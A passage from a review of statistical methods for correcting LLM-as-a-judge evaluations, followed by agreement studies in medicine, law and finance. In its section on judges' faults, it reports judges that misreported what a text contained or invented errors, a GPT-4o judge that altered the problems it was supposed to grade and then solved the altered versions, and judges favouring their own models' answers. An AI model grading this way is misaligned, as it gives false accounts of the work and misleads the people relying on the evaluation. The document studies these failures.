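With the original judge, PPI is hardly more precise than the expert labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that shows why. The squared standard error is p(1 − p)/N plus the variance of the judge's errors divided by n. The judge errs on 20 of the 100 labelled explanations, and the variance of its errors (0.186) is nearly as large as the variance of the experts' verdicts (0.21), so measuring the judge's bias is almost as hard as measuring the share of sound explanations directly.

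The sensitivity-specificity correction does worse than ignoring the judge, mostly because specificity has to be estimated from only 30 unsound explanations. PPI++ does better because it gives a weak judge less weight. Experts alone would need about 128 labels, instead of 100, to match its standard error of 0.041. At the rates in Croxford and colleagues' study, the extra 28 labels would take physicians almost five hours, and the judge's 1,100 verdicts would cost $55. That may well be a good bargain, although the judge is far from replacing the experts. With the better judge, PPI++ gets about the same precision from 100 expert labels as experts alone would get from 300.

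### How many expert labels a judge can save

Adding judge verdicts helps only up to a point, because uncertainty about the judge's errors remains. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no unbiased method can give a more precise estimate than 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many expert labels would give alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the invented table, ρ is 0.49, so the limit is 1.31. Even with a million judge verdicts, the 100 expert labels couldn't give a more precise estimate than 131 would alone, and the first 1,000 verdicts already provide most of that gain.

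Agreement is a poor guide to this correlation. In an earlier example, a judge agreed with the experts on 80 of 100 explanations but missed all 16 unsound ones. Its correlation with the experts is close to zero, so its verdicts would help about as much as one extra expert label.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimates how many of a real shopping search engine's top four results were relevant. With human labels for 30 queries, the standard error was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on 60,000 queries, at a cost of $946, reduced it to 3.50, about the same as using human labels alone for 48 queries. The gain levelled off at roughly 100 unlabelled queries for each labelled one, so 3,000 queries would have reduced the error nearly as much for about $47.

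Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the items, but no more often than the output of the model it grades is correct. The limit is then 2, so the judge can save at most half of the expert labels.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 explanations are sound and the judge agrees with the experts on 90, so it makes as many mistakes as there are unsound explanations. In the best case, it catches all ten unsound explanations and raises ten false alarms. ρ² is then 0.44, and 100 expert labels combined with the judge's scores are as informative as 180 expert labels alone. If the judge misses five unsound explanations and raises five false alarms, they are as informative as only 125. A model that rarely fails is hard to evaluate cheaply, because a few mistakes by the judge are enough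 to obscure the failures.

The theorem assumes yes-or-no verdicts and experts who label a random sample. Dorner and colleagues extended it to judges that give a probability, but only for PPI++, not for every unbiased method. They also treat judging and answering as about equally hard. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each expert label worth four, and such a judge may be realistic when it has a reference answer. In the invented table, the judge agrees with the experts on 80% of explanations and only 70% are sound, so the theorem doesn't apply. The correlation formula does apply and gives a much lower limit of 1.31.

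In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain from yes-or-no judges stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those judges are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on them, and a hospital that uses the newest model to grade that same model's explanations may well meet its conditions. The limit also holds for cheap human raters, such as students standing in for consultants.

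As a quick check, Arawjo (2026) suggests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The judge in the table has a ρ² of 0.24, just above the lower threshold, while the better judge has 0.73. Arawjo's software does not compute corrections from fewer than 15 human labels.

### What the corrections assume

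The experts must label a random sample. If they had read only the 18 explanations that the judge failed, they would have passed four of them. The judge would have looked 22 points too strict, and the PPI estimate of the share of sound explanations would have been an impossible 102%. Experts can still read some kinds of explanation more often than others, as long as the researcher sets the probability of choosing each one and weights the results accordingly.

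The expert labels must also be right. If the experts missed errors in ten of the explanations they passed, only 60% of the sample should have passed, but the target of all the methods is still 70%.

The standard errors above also assume that the explanations are independent. If 100 explanations concern only 20 patients, a judge's mistake about one case will probably affect its scores for several explanations, so the real uncertainty is larger. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) found in *LUCID* that standard errors roughly tripled when they allowed for this kind of grouping in solutions to maths problems.

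Finally, the judge must err in the same way on the labelled items and the new ones. What has to stay the same depends on the method, which matters when the hospital changes its model. Suppose only 40% of a new model's explanations are sound and the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The judge will pass about 70% of the new explanations. If the hospital reuses the old expert labels, the sensitivity-specificity correction correctly gives 40%. PPI gives 58%, because it subtracts the old average error of 12 points when the judge's pass rate is now 30 points too high. PPI++ gives about 65%, because it relies even more on the old expert labels.

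### Which correction to use

Chen and colleagues recommend a different method from Lee and colleagues, largely because the two groups assume different situations. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled items are a random part of the batch. They proved that, under this assumption and with large samples, optimally tuned PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no verdicts, followed by PPI and then the sensitivity-specificity correction. In their simulations, PPI++ gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI. When the judge was right only 60% of the time on both sound and unsound items, the sensitivity-specificity intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

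They also tested the methods on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with the sensitivity-specificity correction. The correction's intervals were almost uninformative, because a win rate has to be between 0 and 1. But the comparison doesn't show that the judges were worth using, since the labelled votes alone, only about 41 to 49 for each pair of models, would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula.

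Lee and colleagues consider the case where experts labelled an earlier sample whose mix of sound and unsound answers differs from the new batch's. In their simulation, the true share of sound answers was 0.5 in the new batch and between 0.25 and 0.75 in the labelled sample. Only the sensitivity-specificity correction stayed unbiased throughout, though they acknowledge that it can be imprecise. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can beat the same number of human labels used alone. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini did well enough on an easier benchmark.

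Fiedler tested the assumption that a judge's sensitivity and specificity carry over from one model to another. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, as judge, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The sensitivity-specificity correction, using the same error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++, using separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate was 15 points and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true 4.8-point difference. On maths questions, the models were practically tied and the judge's J didn't differ clearly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma about 9 points behind.

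This makes reusing old labels hard to defend for explanations. A new model may write more fluently or make subtler mistakes, and either could lower the judge's specificity. When experts can label a random sample of the new model's explanations, PPI++ is the better choice. When they can't, the sensitivity-specificity correction is the only one of these methods that could be right, and it still needs at least a small fresh sample to check that the judge's error rates haven't changed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, building the judge's true and false positive rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate, and one version lets these rates vary between kinds of output.

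### Steps of reasoning

Murugaboopathy and colleagues applied such corrections to the scoring of reasoning steps. They used PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to maths problems in which people had marked every step, and had GPT-5-mini mark 594,690 of the steps as sound or unsound. The human markers passed 91.3% of the steps and GPT-5-mini passed 83.1%. GPT-5-mini became stricter as a solution went on, passing about 60% of the steps in the last fifth of each solution, where the human markers passed 92%.

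The researchers then described this bias to GPT-5-mini in the prompt and had it mark steps again. On 1,000 test steps, the gap between its pass rate and the people's fell from 7.8 points to 0.9, and its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. However, passing every step would have been 91.6% accurate. On a set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, a difference within the noise. The feedback made the judge pass more steps, which helps when estimating the share of sound steps, but it hardly improved the judge's ability to distinguish sound steps from unsound ones.

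They also estimated how a step's soundness depends on its type, position and length and on the problem's difficulty. Besides PPI, they used design-based supervised learning (DSL). This method trains a separate model to predict the human mark from the judge's mark and the step's features, then corrects the predictions using the human-labelled sample. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the regression coefficients was 0.84 with DSL and 6.09 with the human labels alone. DSL was also more accurate than PPI. Using human labels alone was as accurate as DSL at about 1,200 labels and slightly more accurate between roughly 2,900 and 17,000.

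The result at 200 labels is less impressive than it looks, because the estimates from human labels alone were probably very unreliable. Two hundred steps include only about 17 unsound ones, which is very few for a regression with ten coefficients. The gain also does not carry over to estimating the overall share of sound steps. A judge that is right 57% of the time on a balanced set correlates so weakly with the human marks that, by Dorner and colleagues' formula, it would add about 1% to the value of the labels.

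DSL's predictions for individual steps also helped identify correct solutions. When the researchers ranked several solutions to each problem by the average predicted soundness of their steps, the top one had the right final answer 13.7 percentage points more often than when they ranked by GPT-5-mini's raw marks. Ranking by the human marks did equally well. DSL matched the human marks partly because its probabilities break ties that yes-or-no marks leave, so the match doesn't mean that its predictions were as accurate as the people.

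### The chance that one explanation is sound

For a single explanation, the simplest method is to look up similar cases. In the invented table, the judge passes 82 explanations, of which 66 are sound, so a pass raises the chance that an explanation is sound from 70% to about 80%. The judge fails 18, of which 4 are sound, so a fail lowers the chance to about 22%. Bayes' rule gives the same answers from the judge's error rates: the chance is θ × q1 / p after a pass and θ × (1 − q1) / (1 − p) after a fail.

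The rule also shows that the chance that a passed explanation is sound depends on the share of sound explanations in the set being judged. The figures below give this chance for different shares, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity held fixed.

| Share of explanations that are sound | Chance after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | 8% |
| 70% | 80% | 22% |
| 90% | 94% | 52% |

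In the bottom row, an explanation that the judge fails is still more likely than not to be sound, so a doctor who sees only the word "fail" and rejects it would be wrong about half the time. A hospital therefore has to estimate the share for its own model before it can tell doctors how much to trust a verdict.

Each of these probabilities is an average over all explanations that got the same verdict. The estimates are also rough. For example, the 22% is based on 18 explanations, and its 95% interval is about 9% to 45%. A judge that scores explanations from 1 to 5 can distinguish them more finely, but each score then needs enough expert-labelled examples.

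### When every rater can be wrong

So far the expert's verdict has counted as the truth, but in most co-scoring the expert and the judge can both be wrong. Suppose the expert verdicts in the table came from a careful panel, and that a single busy expert passes 90% of sound explanations and fails 90% of unsound ones. If the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, Bayes' rule can combine their verdicts. When the expert passes an explanation, the chance that it is sound is about 95%. If the judge also passes it, the chance rises only to 97%, but if the judge fails it, the chance drops to 72%. When the expert fails an explanation and the judge passes it, the chance is 31%. This judge is therefore much more useful for flagging explanations that may be unsound than for confirming an expert's pass.

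The calculation requires known error rates. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them without a panel, for clinicians who disagreed about the same patients. Their method is a latent-variable model, which treats the truth about each item as a hidden quantity that every rater reports with some error. It starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the chance that each item is sound, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. A rater who often disagrees with the others gets high estimated error rates and so has less influence.

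One expert and one language model judge are not enough to estimate these quantities. Their verdicts fill a four-cell table, which gives three independent numbers, but the statistical model has five unknowns: the share of sound items and two error rates for each rater. Estimating them requires at least three raters or some items for which the truth is known.

The same logic gives the best weights for a jury. If the jurors err independently, each verdict should be weighted by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for a sound explanation and its probability for an unsound one. For the judge in the table, a pass counts +0.57 and a fail counts −2.10, so a fail deserves almost four times the weight of a pass. A simple majority vote weights them equally, which can make a jury worse than a single juror at catching unsound explanations. Three independent jurors like this judge, voting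 by majority, would pass 99% of the sound explanations, compared with 94% for one juror. But they would catch only 45% of the unsound ones, compared with 47% for one juror, because each juror misses more than half of them.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Bridge, a latent-variable model for scores on a scale. It assumes that each text has a hidden score that reflects human preference, and that people's ratings follow from this score with some randomness. The language-model judge's hidden score is a multiple of the human one, plus contributions from features such as the text's length or tone. To fit Bridge, the researcher first estimates the probability of each rating from the judge, using either its output probabilities or repeated queries, and converts these probabilities into the judge's hidden score. A regression on a small set of human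 ratings then estimates how the human score depends on the judge's score and the features.

If the judge favours long explanations more than people do, Bridge estimates how much length contributes to the difference and subtracts it. With six judges and two benchmarks, Maia Polo and colleagues found that the adjusted scores agreed better with human ratings and gave better-calibrated probabilities. However, if length impresses the human raters as much as it impresses the judge, Bridge finds no difference to subtract and the shared bias remains. Bridge can therefore correct a judge of explanations towards what the raters find convincing, which is only as good as their knowledge of the subject.

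### Jurors with the same blind spots

Dawid and Skene's method and the weights above both assume that, once the truth is known, raters make mistakes independently of one another. Language models trained on similar text probably violate this assumption. Suppose three jurors like the judge in the table all pass an explanation. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that it is sound is 93%. If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third verdicts add no information and the chance stays at 80%. In that case, a doctor who relies on the 93% figure would expect about 7 in 100 such explanations to be unsound, when the actual number is 20.

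Mistakes shared by the model judges can also cause the method to give the expert too little weight. If four model judges accept a false claim about the cause of a birth defect and one physician rejects it, the majority vote favors the claim, so the first round of estimation counts the rejection as the physician's error. If this happens often enough, the physician appears unreliable and the physician's scores get less weight, while the method treats the judges' agreement as stronger evidence that they are right. Using an outside source, either a panel or a test result, to set the correct answers for some items guards against this.

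Related mistakes between the judge and the graded model also matter. Dorner and colleagues considered a judge that grades answers to two-choice questions by comparing them with its own. If the graded models are right wherever the judge is right, and sometimes where it is wrong, the judge ranks them in reverse order of accuracy. This happens because a better model correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks those answers as errors.

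Combined scores therefore still need correcting. Arawjo describes a realistic analysis in which researchers pooled several judges, checked them against two human raters and found "substantial agreement". The judges' raw scores still produced a highly significant result that was false. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because a judge with little random error makes even a small consistent bias look significant. A simple remedy when estimating the share of sound explanations is to treat the whole jury as one judge and apply PPI++ to its final verdict. The expert-labelled sample then measures the jury's joint errors, whether or not its members err independently.

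### Deciding what the experts read

A judge can also decide which explanations experts should read. The usual proposal is to let the judge score the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to experts. A pass or fail alone is a weak basis for this, because in the invented example about 20% of passes and 22% of fails are wrong. If experts read all 200 explanations that the judge fails in the new batch, they can expect to find about 44 sound ones and 156 unsound ones. That would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each, and about 160 unsound explanations would remain among the 800 passes.

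Disagreement within a jury is more informative if the jurors err independently. If experts read every explanation that at least one of three such jurors fails, they would read about 37 in 100, and about 5 unsound explanations in 100 would go undetected. If the jurors all make the same errors, they never disagree. The experts would then read only 18 in 100, but 16 unsound explanations in 100 would go undetected.

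Routing also interferes with estimating the share. Dorner and colleagues warn that letting judges abstain when unsure can bias an evaluation if they abstain more often on a good model's output than on a bad one's, or the reverse. Estimating the share also calls for different expert labels than finding errors does. For the most precise estimate in the invented batch, about four in five expert labels should go to explanations that the judge passes, which is roughly what random choice would give. An expert looking for errors would rather read the explanations that the judge fails.

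A hospital can serve both aims by sending experts every explanation that any juror fails, plus a random tenth of the rest, and giving each explanation from that tenth ten times the weight in the estimate. The random tenth also gives the experts a chance to find mistakes that all the jurors share.

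## Agreement studies in medicine

The judge in the invented table agrees with the experts on 80% of explanations and has a kappa of 0.46. Judges in published medical studies usually do better. Li and colleagues collected the following results from 134 healthcare studies.

| Judge compared with human experts | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
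| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

At least one study supplied two of these measures, so the table draws on at most 35 of the 134 studies. It may also overstate how well the judges agree with experts, since researchers who find poor agreement have less reason to publish the figure. The medians come from different sets of studies, so they don't describe one typical judge.

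Agreement depended heavily on the task. A judge that checked 13,290 statements in accounts of hospital stays agreed with experts 89% of the time, while agreement on counselling replies was 73%. The highest figure, 96%, came from a jury of four models that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Explanations of a diagnosis are open-ended text, so agreement on them is probably closer to the lower figures.

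In three of the reviewed studies, a single agreement figure leaves out a lot. In the first, raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to one rating being much more common than the others. But these two numbers imply chance agreement of about 51%, close to the 50% that two equally common ratings would produce.

In another study, a judge of medical summaries agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. The first standard is very lenient because when experts split on a yes-or-no question, either verdict matches at least one of them. The judge therefore can't be marked wrong on the hardest items.

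Claude Opus 4.6 is the most worrying case. Its kappa was 0.78 when it checked medical concepts and 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. A drop this large suggests that it missed many of the alterations, although a different mix of valid and invalid items can lower kappa on its own. Hospitals need judges mainly to catch faulty explanations, and a validation sample with few of them is weak evidence of how a judge will handle them.

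### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

Most of the reviewed studies used English. An exception is *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), which used 524 questions of the kind that Rwandan community health workers ask when they need clinical advice. Five language models and a local clinician answered the questions, producing about 3,000 answers in English or Kinyarwanda.

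Six Rwandan general practitioners with three to five years' experience worked in two teams of three. In each team, two physicians independently rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, then the third led a discussion of any scores more than a point apart. Five model judges received the same criteria, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore length.

A judge counted as matching the physicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 matched on four criteria, Google's medical model MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and the open model GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 was harsher than the physicians on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight.

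Matching average scores don't show agreement on individual answers, which was low. The average weighted kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a physician, 0.32 between two physicians and 0.53 between two judges. The judges therefore had some scoring patterns in common that differed from the physicians'.

One of these tendencies was to give long answers higher scores. Despite the instruction to ignore length, one standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.20 for the physicians, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. Claude's scores were the closest to the physicians' on average, but length had one of the strongest effects on them. GPT-5 scored much too harshly, but length affected its scores as mildly as it affected the physicians'.

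Combining the judges helped only a little. A jury with equal weights matched the physicians on one criterion. The best weighted jury, mostly Claude and Gemini, matched them on five, one more than Claude alone. The researchers chose its weights to fit these physicians' scores as closely as possible, so the gain would probably be smaller with new raters.

No judge or jury matched the physicians on demographic bias. The judges gave almost every answer a perfect score, whereas the physicians found bias in some answers and disagreed among themselves about it. The other of the two worst results was for irrelevant content, which every judge except GPT-5 scored too leniently. The judges were less lenient towards answers that omitted important information.

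Both criteria require a rater to object to something in an answer that may be accurate and complete. A judge can look for omissions by comparing an answer with what a full answer would contain, but detecting bias or padding requires information about who will use the answer and what that person needs. Williams and colleagues also think that the physicians' main advantage was their knowledge of the clinical context. This knowledge can't fully explain the difference, because the judges did not fail in the same way on a criterion about understanding local conditions.

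MedGemma's average distance from the physicians' scores was 0.24 points larger in Kinyarwanda than in English, and GPT-5's was 0.12 points larger, while Claude's barely changed and GPT-OSS's shrank. The juries were about as accurate in both languages.

Scoring an answer in Kinyarwanda cost 12 cents with Claude, the most expensive model, and $9.17 with a physician. But on seven of the eleven criteria, the cheaper scores hadn't been shown to match the physicians' even on average.

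### Seven questions about psychosis

The criteria in the Rwanda study were broad, and each had a five-point scale. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) used narrower criteria in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. They turned published case descriptions into 16 messages from people with delusions or hallucinations and collected replies from four chatbots. With help from clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply was safe, such as whether it failed to suggest professional help.

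Two people without clinical training answered all seven questions for each of the 64 replies. Their kappa was 0.80, and they settled their disagreements together. The study therefore measures agreement with careful lay raters, not with clinicians, although clinicians helped write the criteria.

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with this consensus with a kappa of 0.75, Qwen with 0.68 and Kimi with 0.56. The majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. This can happen when one model is clearly better than the others, because the two weaker models can outvote it.

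The jury's kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help and 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. It is easy to check whether a reply mentions a professional, but judging whether it encourages a delusion takes more interpretation. When one user claimed to have the power to grant wishes and described green shadows trying to steal it, Llama suggested a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", depending on the nature of the powers. That reply plainly embellishes the delusion, but many others are less clear. Each kappa is also imprecise because it is based on only 64 replies.

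The study also shows that raters can agree on a criterion without settling whether it is right. One of the seven questions treats challenging a delusion as unsafe, but Reese and colleagues also cite clinical guidance that recommends encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. A chatbot may well need a different rule from a therapist, but that depends on what happens to patients, which kappa does not measure.

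### Checking HealthBench's grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses the most specific criteria. For each health conversation, physicians wrote criteria for what a good answer should do and which errors it should avoid, and assigned points to each. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

OpenAI compared its GPT-4.1 grader with physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data as 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

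Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". The score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader matched. The score for "not met" is calculated the same way. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. The actual grader scored 0.709, which is well above that but far from the maximum of 1.

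*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 of the combinations and got 0.707. This confirms the calculation, but the study used the same physicians' verdicts, so it adds no evidence that those verdicts were right.

Agreement between physicians, the human standard, was also modest. They disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. Two physicians who assigned verdicts at random, each marking 77% as met, would have disagreed on about 35%, so the physicians' kappa was about 0.37.

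When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most extreme physicians, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but were not higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Better-specified cases might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

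In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) checked newer graders while adapting 79 of the consultations for Japan. Two physicians judged one model's answers against each criterion, and a group that included physicians settled the disagreements. Nine grader setups had F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled labels, while the two physicians' F1 with each other was 0.756.

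Settled labels are easier to match than a single colleague's verdicts, so this doesn't show that the graders were better than the physicians. The more useful finding may be that a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, did as well as Claude Opus 5.5, so a hospital could run a good grader on its own computers.

### When the criteria are the problem

A grader can apply every criterion as a physician would and still give a dangerous answer a high score. To test this, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, introduced one clinical error into each answer in a set, changed nothing else, and scored the original and altered versions with the same criteria. In their opening example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scores about the same as the safe version.

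On HealthBench, the two versions most often received identical scores. With ties counted as half, the original beat the altered version 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random scores. On HealthBench Professional, a later set with far fewer criteria per question, the result was close to chance.

Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of these reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous about some kinds of error, including wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, yet these were among the errors the scores detected worst.

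Changing the grader didn't solve this, as identical scores were still the most common result with two other models. The main problem was that the people who wrote the criteria couldn't anticipate every mistake. If a criterion covers only whether an answer recommends paracetamol, a physician and a model judge will both mark it as met even when the dose is dangerous. They agree perfectly, but neither verdict covers the dose. One limitation is that the study's planted errors may differ from those that models make on their own.

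Criteria can also be wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from HealthBench itself, not from translation or differences between countries. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first-aid advice. Another set of criteria both rewarded and penalised an answer for telling the patient to stop a particular drug.

Other criteria were right only in their original country. In a chest-pain case from Brazil, the translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. After physicians changed these to Japan's 119, 48 of the same answers met the criterion. Such corrections changed individual verdicts much more than the overall ranking of 18 models, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the scores for single answers are sound.

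### Faults of the judges themselves

Li and colleagues found that judges often mistake fluent prose for accuracy, clear organisation for completeness and a confident tone for expertise. In one study of summaries of patients' records, judges were poor at detecting invented facts. On some measures they followed experts' scores less closely than BERTScore did, a simple program that compares a text with a reference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which long answers still received high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

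Ansari and colleagues tested whether language models favour their own answers when acting as judges. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with the average rank it got from the other seven. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average.

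Removing the scoring criteria didn't eliminate the bias, and revealing the models' names slightly weakened it, so hiding names offers little protection. Because the comparison is with other model judges, it can't show which ranking physicians would have preferred.

Other results on this bias are less uniform. In Rwanda, Gemini and GPT-5 favoured answers from their own model families, while MedGemma rated its own family's answers slightly lower. The physicians had the strongest preference, for answers by fellow clinicians. This may be bias, or those answers may have suited local practice better. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found that judges' verdicts on French medical answers also depended on which model had written the answer. This is another reason to recheck a judge when a hospital changes the model that writes the answers.

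Li and colleagues, like Chi and colleagues, suspect that related models also miss the same kinds of errors. A model's preference for its own answers doesn't prove this, since a familiar style could produce the same preference.

The review also describes judges that misreported what a text contained or criticised errors that weren't there. A GPT-4o judge of clinical-trial designs changed the matching problems it was supposed to grade and then solved the changed versions.

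Without experts, it is hard to tell whether a language model judge has invented a flaw. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score an AI coach for dental hygiene students. One judge reported that the coach had invented facts, but none of the others confirmed this. That judge may have made up the errors or been the only one to notice them. DeShong and colleagues use such comparisons to discard unsuitable judges before experts spend time on them, not to validate the judges that remain.

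### Evidence for the remedies

More specific criteria have the best support. In Farrow and colleagues' tests, criteria written for one question detected planted errors slightly better than general ones. When they added criteria for each type of error they had planted, the grader caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended. In practice, nobody knows in advance which errors to list.

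**Looking up the facts** avoids that difficulty. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs in which the original and altered answers had tied, split the answers into separate claims and searched for evidence on each. The search flagged the planted error in about 78% of pairs, but it also flagged something in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals, so some of those flags may have been right, but a physician would have to look into all of them. Only six of the 134 studies in Li and colleagues' review gave the judge outside material to consult.

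Juries have mixed results. Li and colleagues note that juries were among the judges with the highest agreement, including one that reached 90% on lung-cancer questions. But the juries and single judges had different tasks, and some of the juries' tasks may have been easier. When researchers compared a jury with its own members on the same items, the jury gained one criterion out of eleven in the Rwanda study and nothing in the psychosis study.

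**Reasoning before the verdict** helped in one study but not in another. Croxford and colleagues found that reasoning models were the best judges of hospital summaries. The best, o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with the human raters and beat both models trained for the task and groups of models working together. In Hisada and colleagues' test, Qwen did better with reasoning switched off. The tasks may explain the difference, since rating how well a summary synthesises a patient's notes requires more reasoning than checking one stated criterion.

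**Stricter instructions** can correct a lenient judge. The review mentions an "ExaminerGPT" for medical students that marked generously until it was prompted to be stricter. Such prompting changes the average mark but may not help the judge distinguish good work from bad, as with GPT-5-mini's marking of maths steps.

Li and colleagues know of no large study that varied the judge's design while keeping the clinical task the same. Until one exists, a hospital can't use published agreement figures to choose between these remedies and has to compare them on its own explanations.

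### Similar to whom, and in what?

Every figure in these studies depends on who supplied the reference labels. The Rwandan physicians were chosen to represent frontline care in their country, and specialists might have scored the same answers differently. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may disagree with physicians because the judge is closer to the truth, but their design can't test this.

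The figures also depend on what the experts rated. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), dermatologists assessed models' diagnoses of skin conditions and the reasoning behind them. A model judge closely matched the dermatologists on whether a diagnosis was correct (F1 of about 0.87 to 0.88). But for the two best models in this part of the study, the dermatologists often gave the reasoning near-maximum ratings for factuality even when the diagnosis was wrong.

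The dermatologists may have been right, since a model can make true statements about skin disease and still choose the wrong disease. The specificity of the reasoning did distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones. On hospital cases, MedGemma's average specificity score was above 4 when its diagnosis was right and just over 1 when it was wrong. A judge that perfectly reproduced the factuality ratings would therefore agree with the experts and still give high scores to explanations of wrong diagnoses. Reproducing the specificity ratings would make a judge far more useful to a doctor deciding whether to trust the answer.

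None of these studies measured whether scoring explanations with a model judge improved patient outcomes. Li and colleagues recommend first running judges on real cases with the scores hidden from clinicians. This would show how often a judge fails in ordinary use. But hidden scores can't affect care, so measuring any benefit to patients would require a trial in which clinicians see the scores.

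## Agreement studies in law, finance, management and security

Outside medicine, the best evidence that a model judge can stand in for an expert comes from law and finance. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals to write 1,100 questions like those they meet at work. Each question came with 10 to 30 criteria for grading the answer. For 101 of the questions, two experts and three model judges each marked every criterion as present or absent in answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

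| Rater | Cohen's kappa with an expert | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because each judge's kappa is averaged over two individual experts and so gets no boost from a panel's averaged opinion. The two better judges score slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1. Without confidence intervals, this is best read as a tie.

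### What the criteria have already decided

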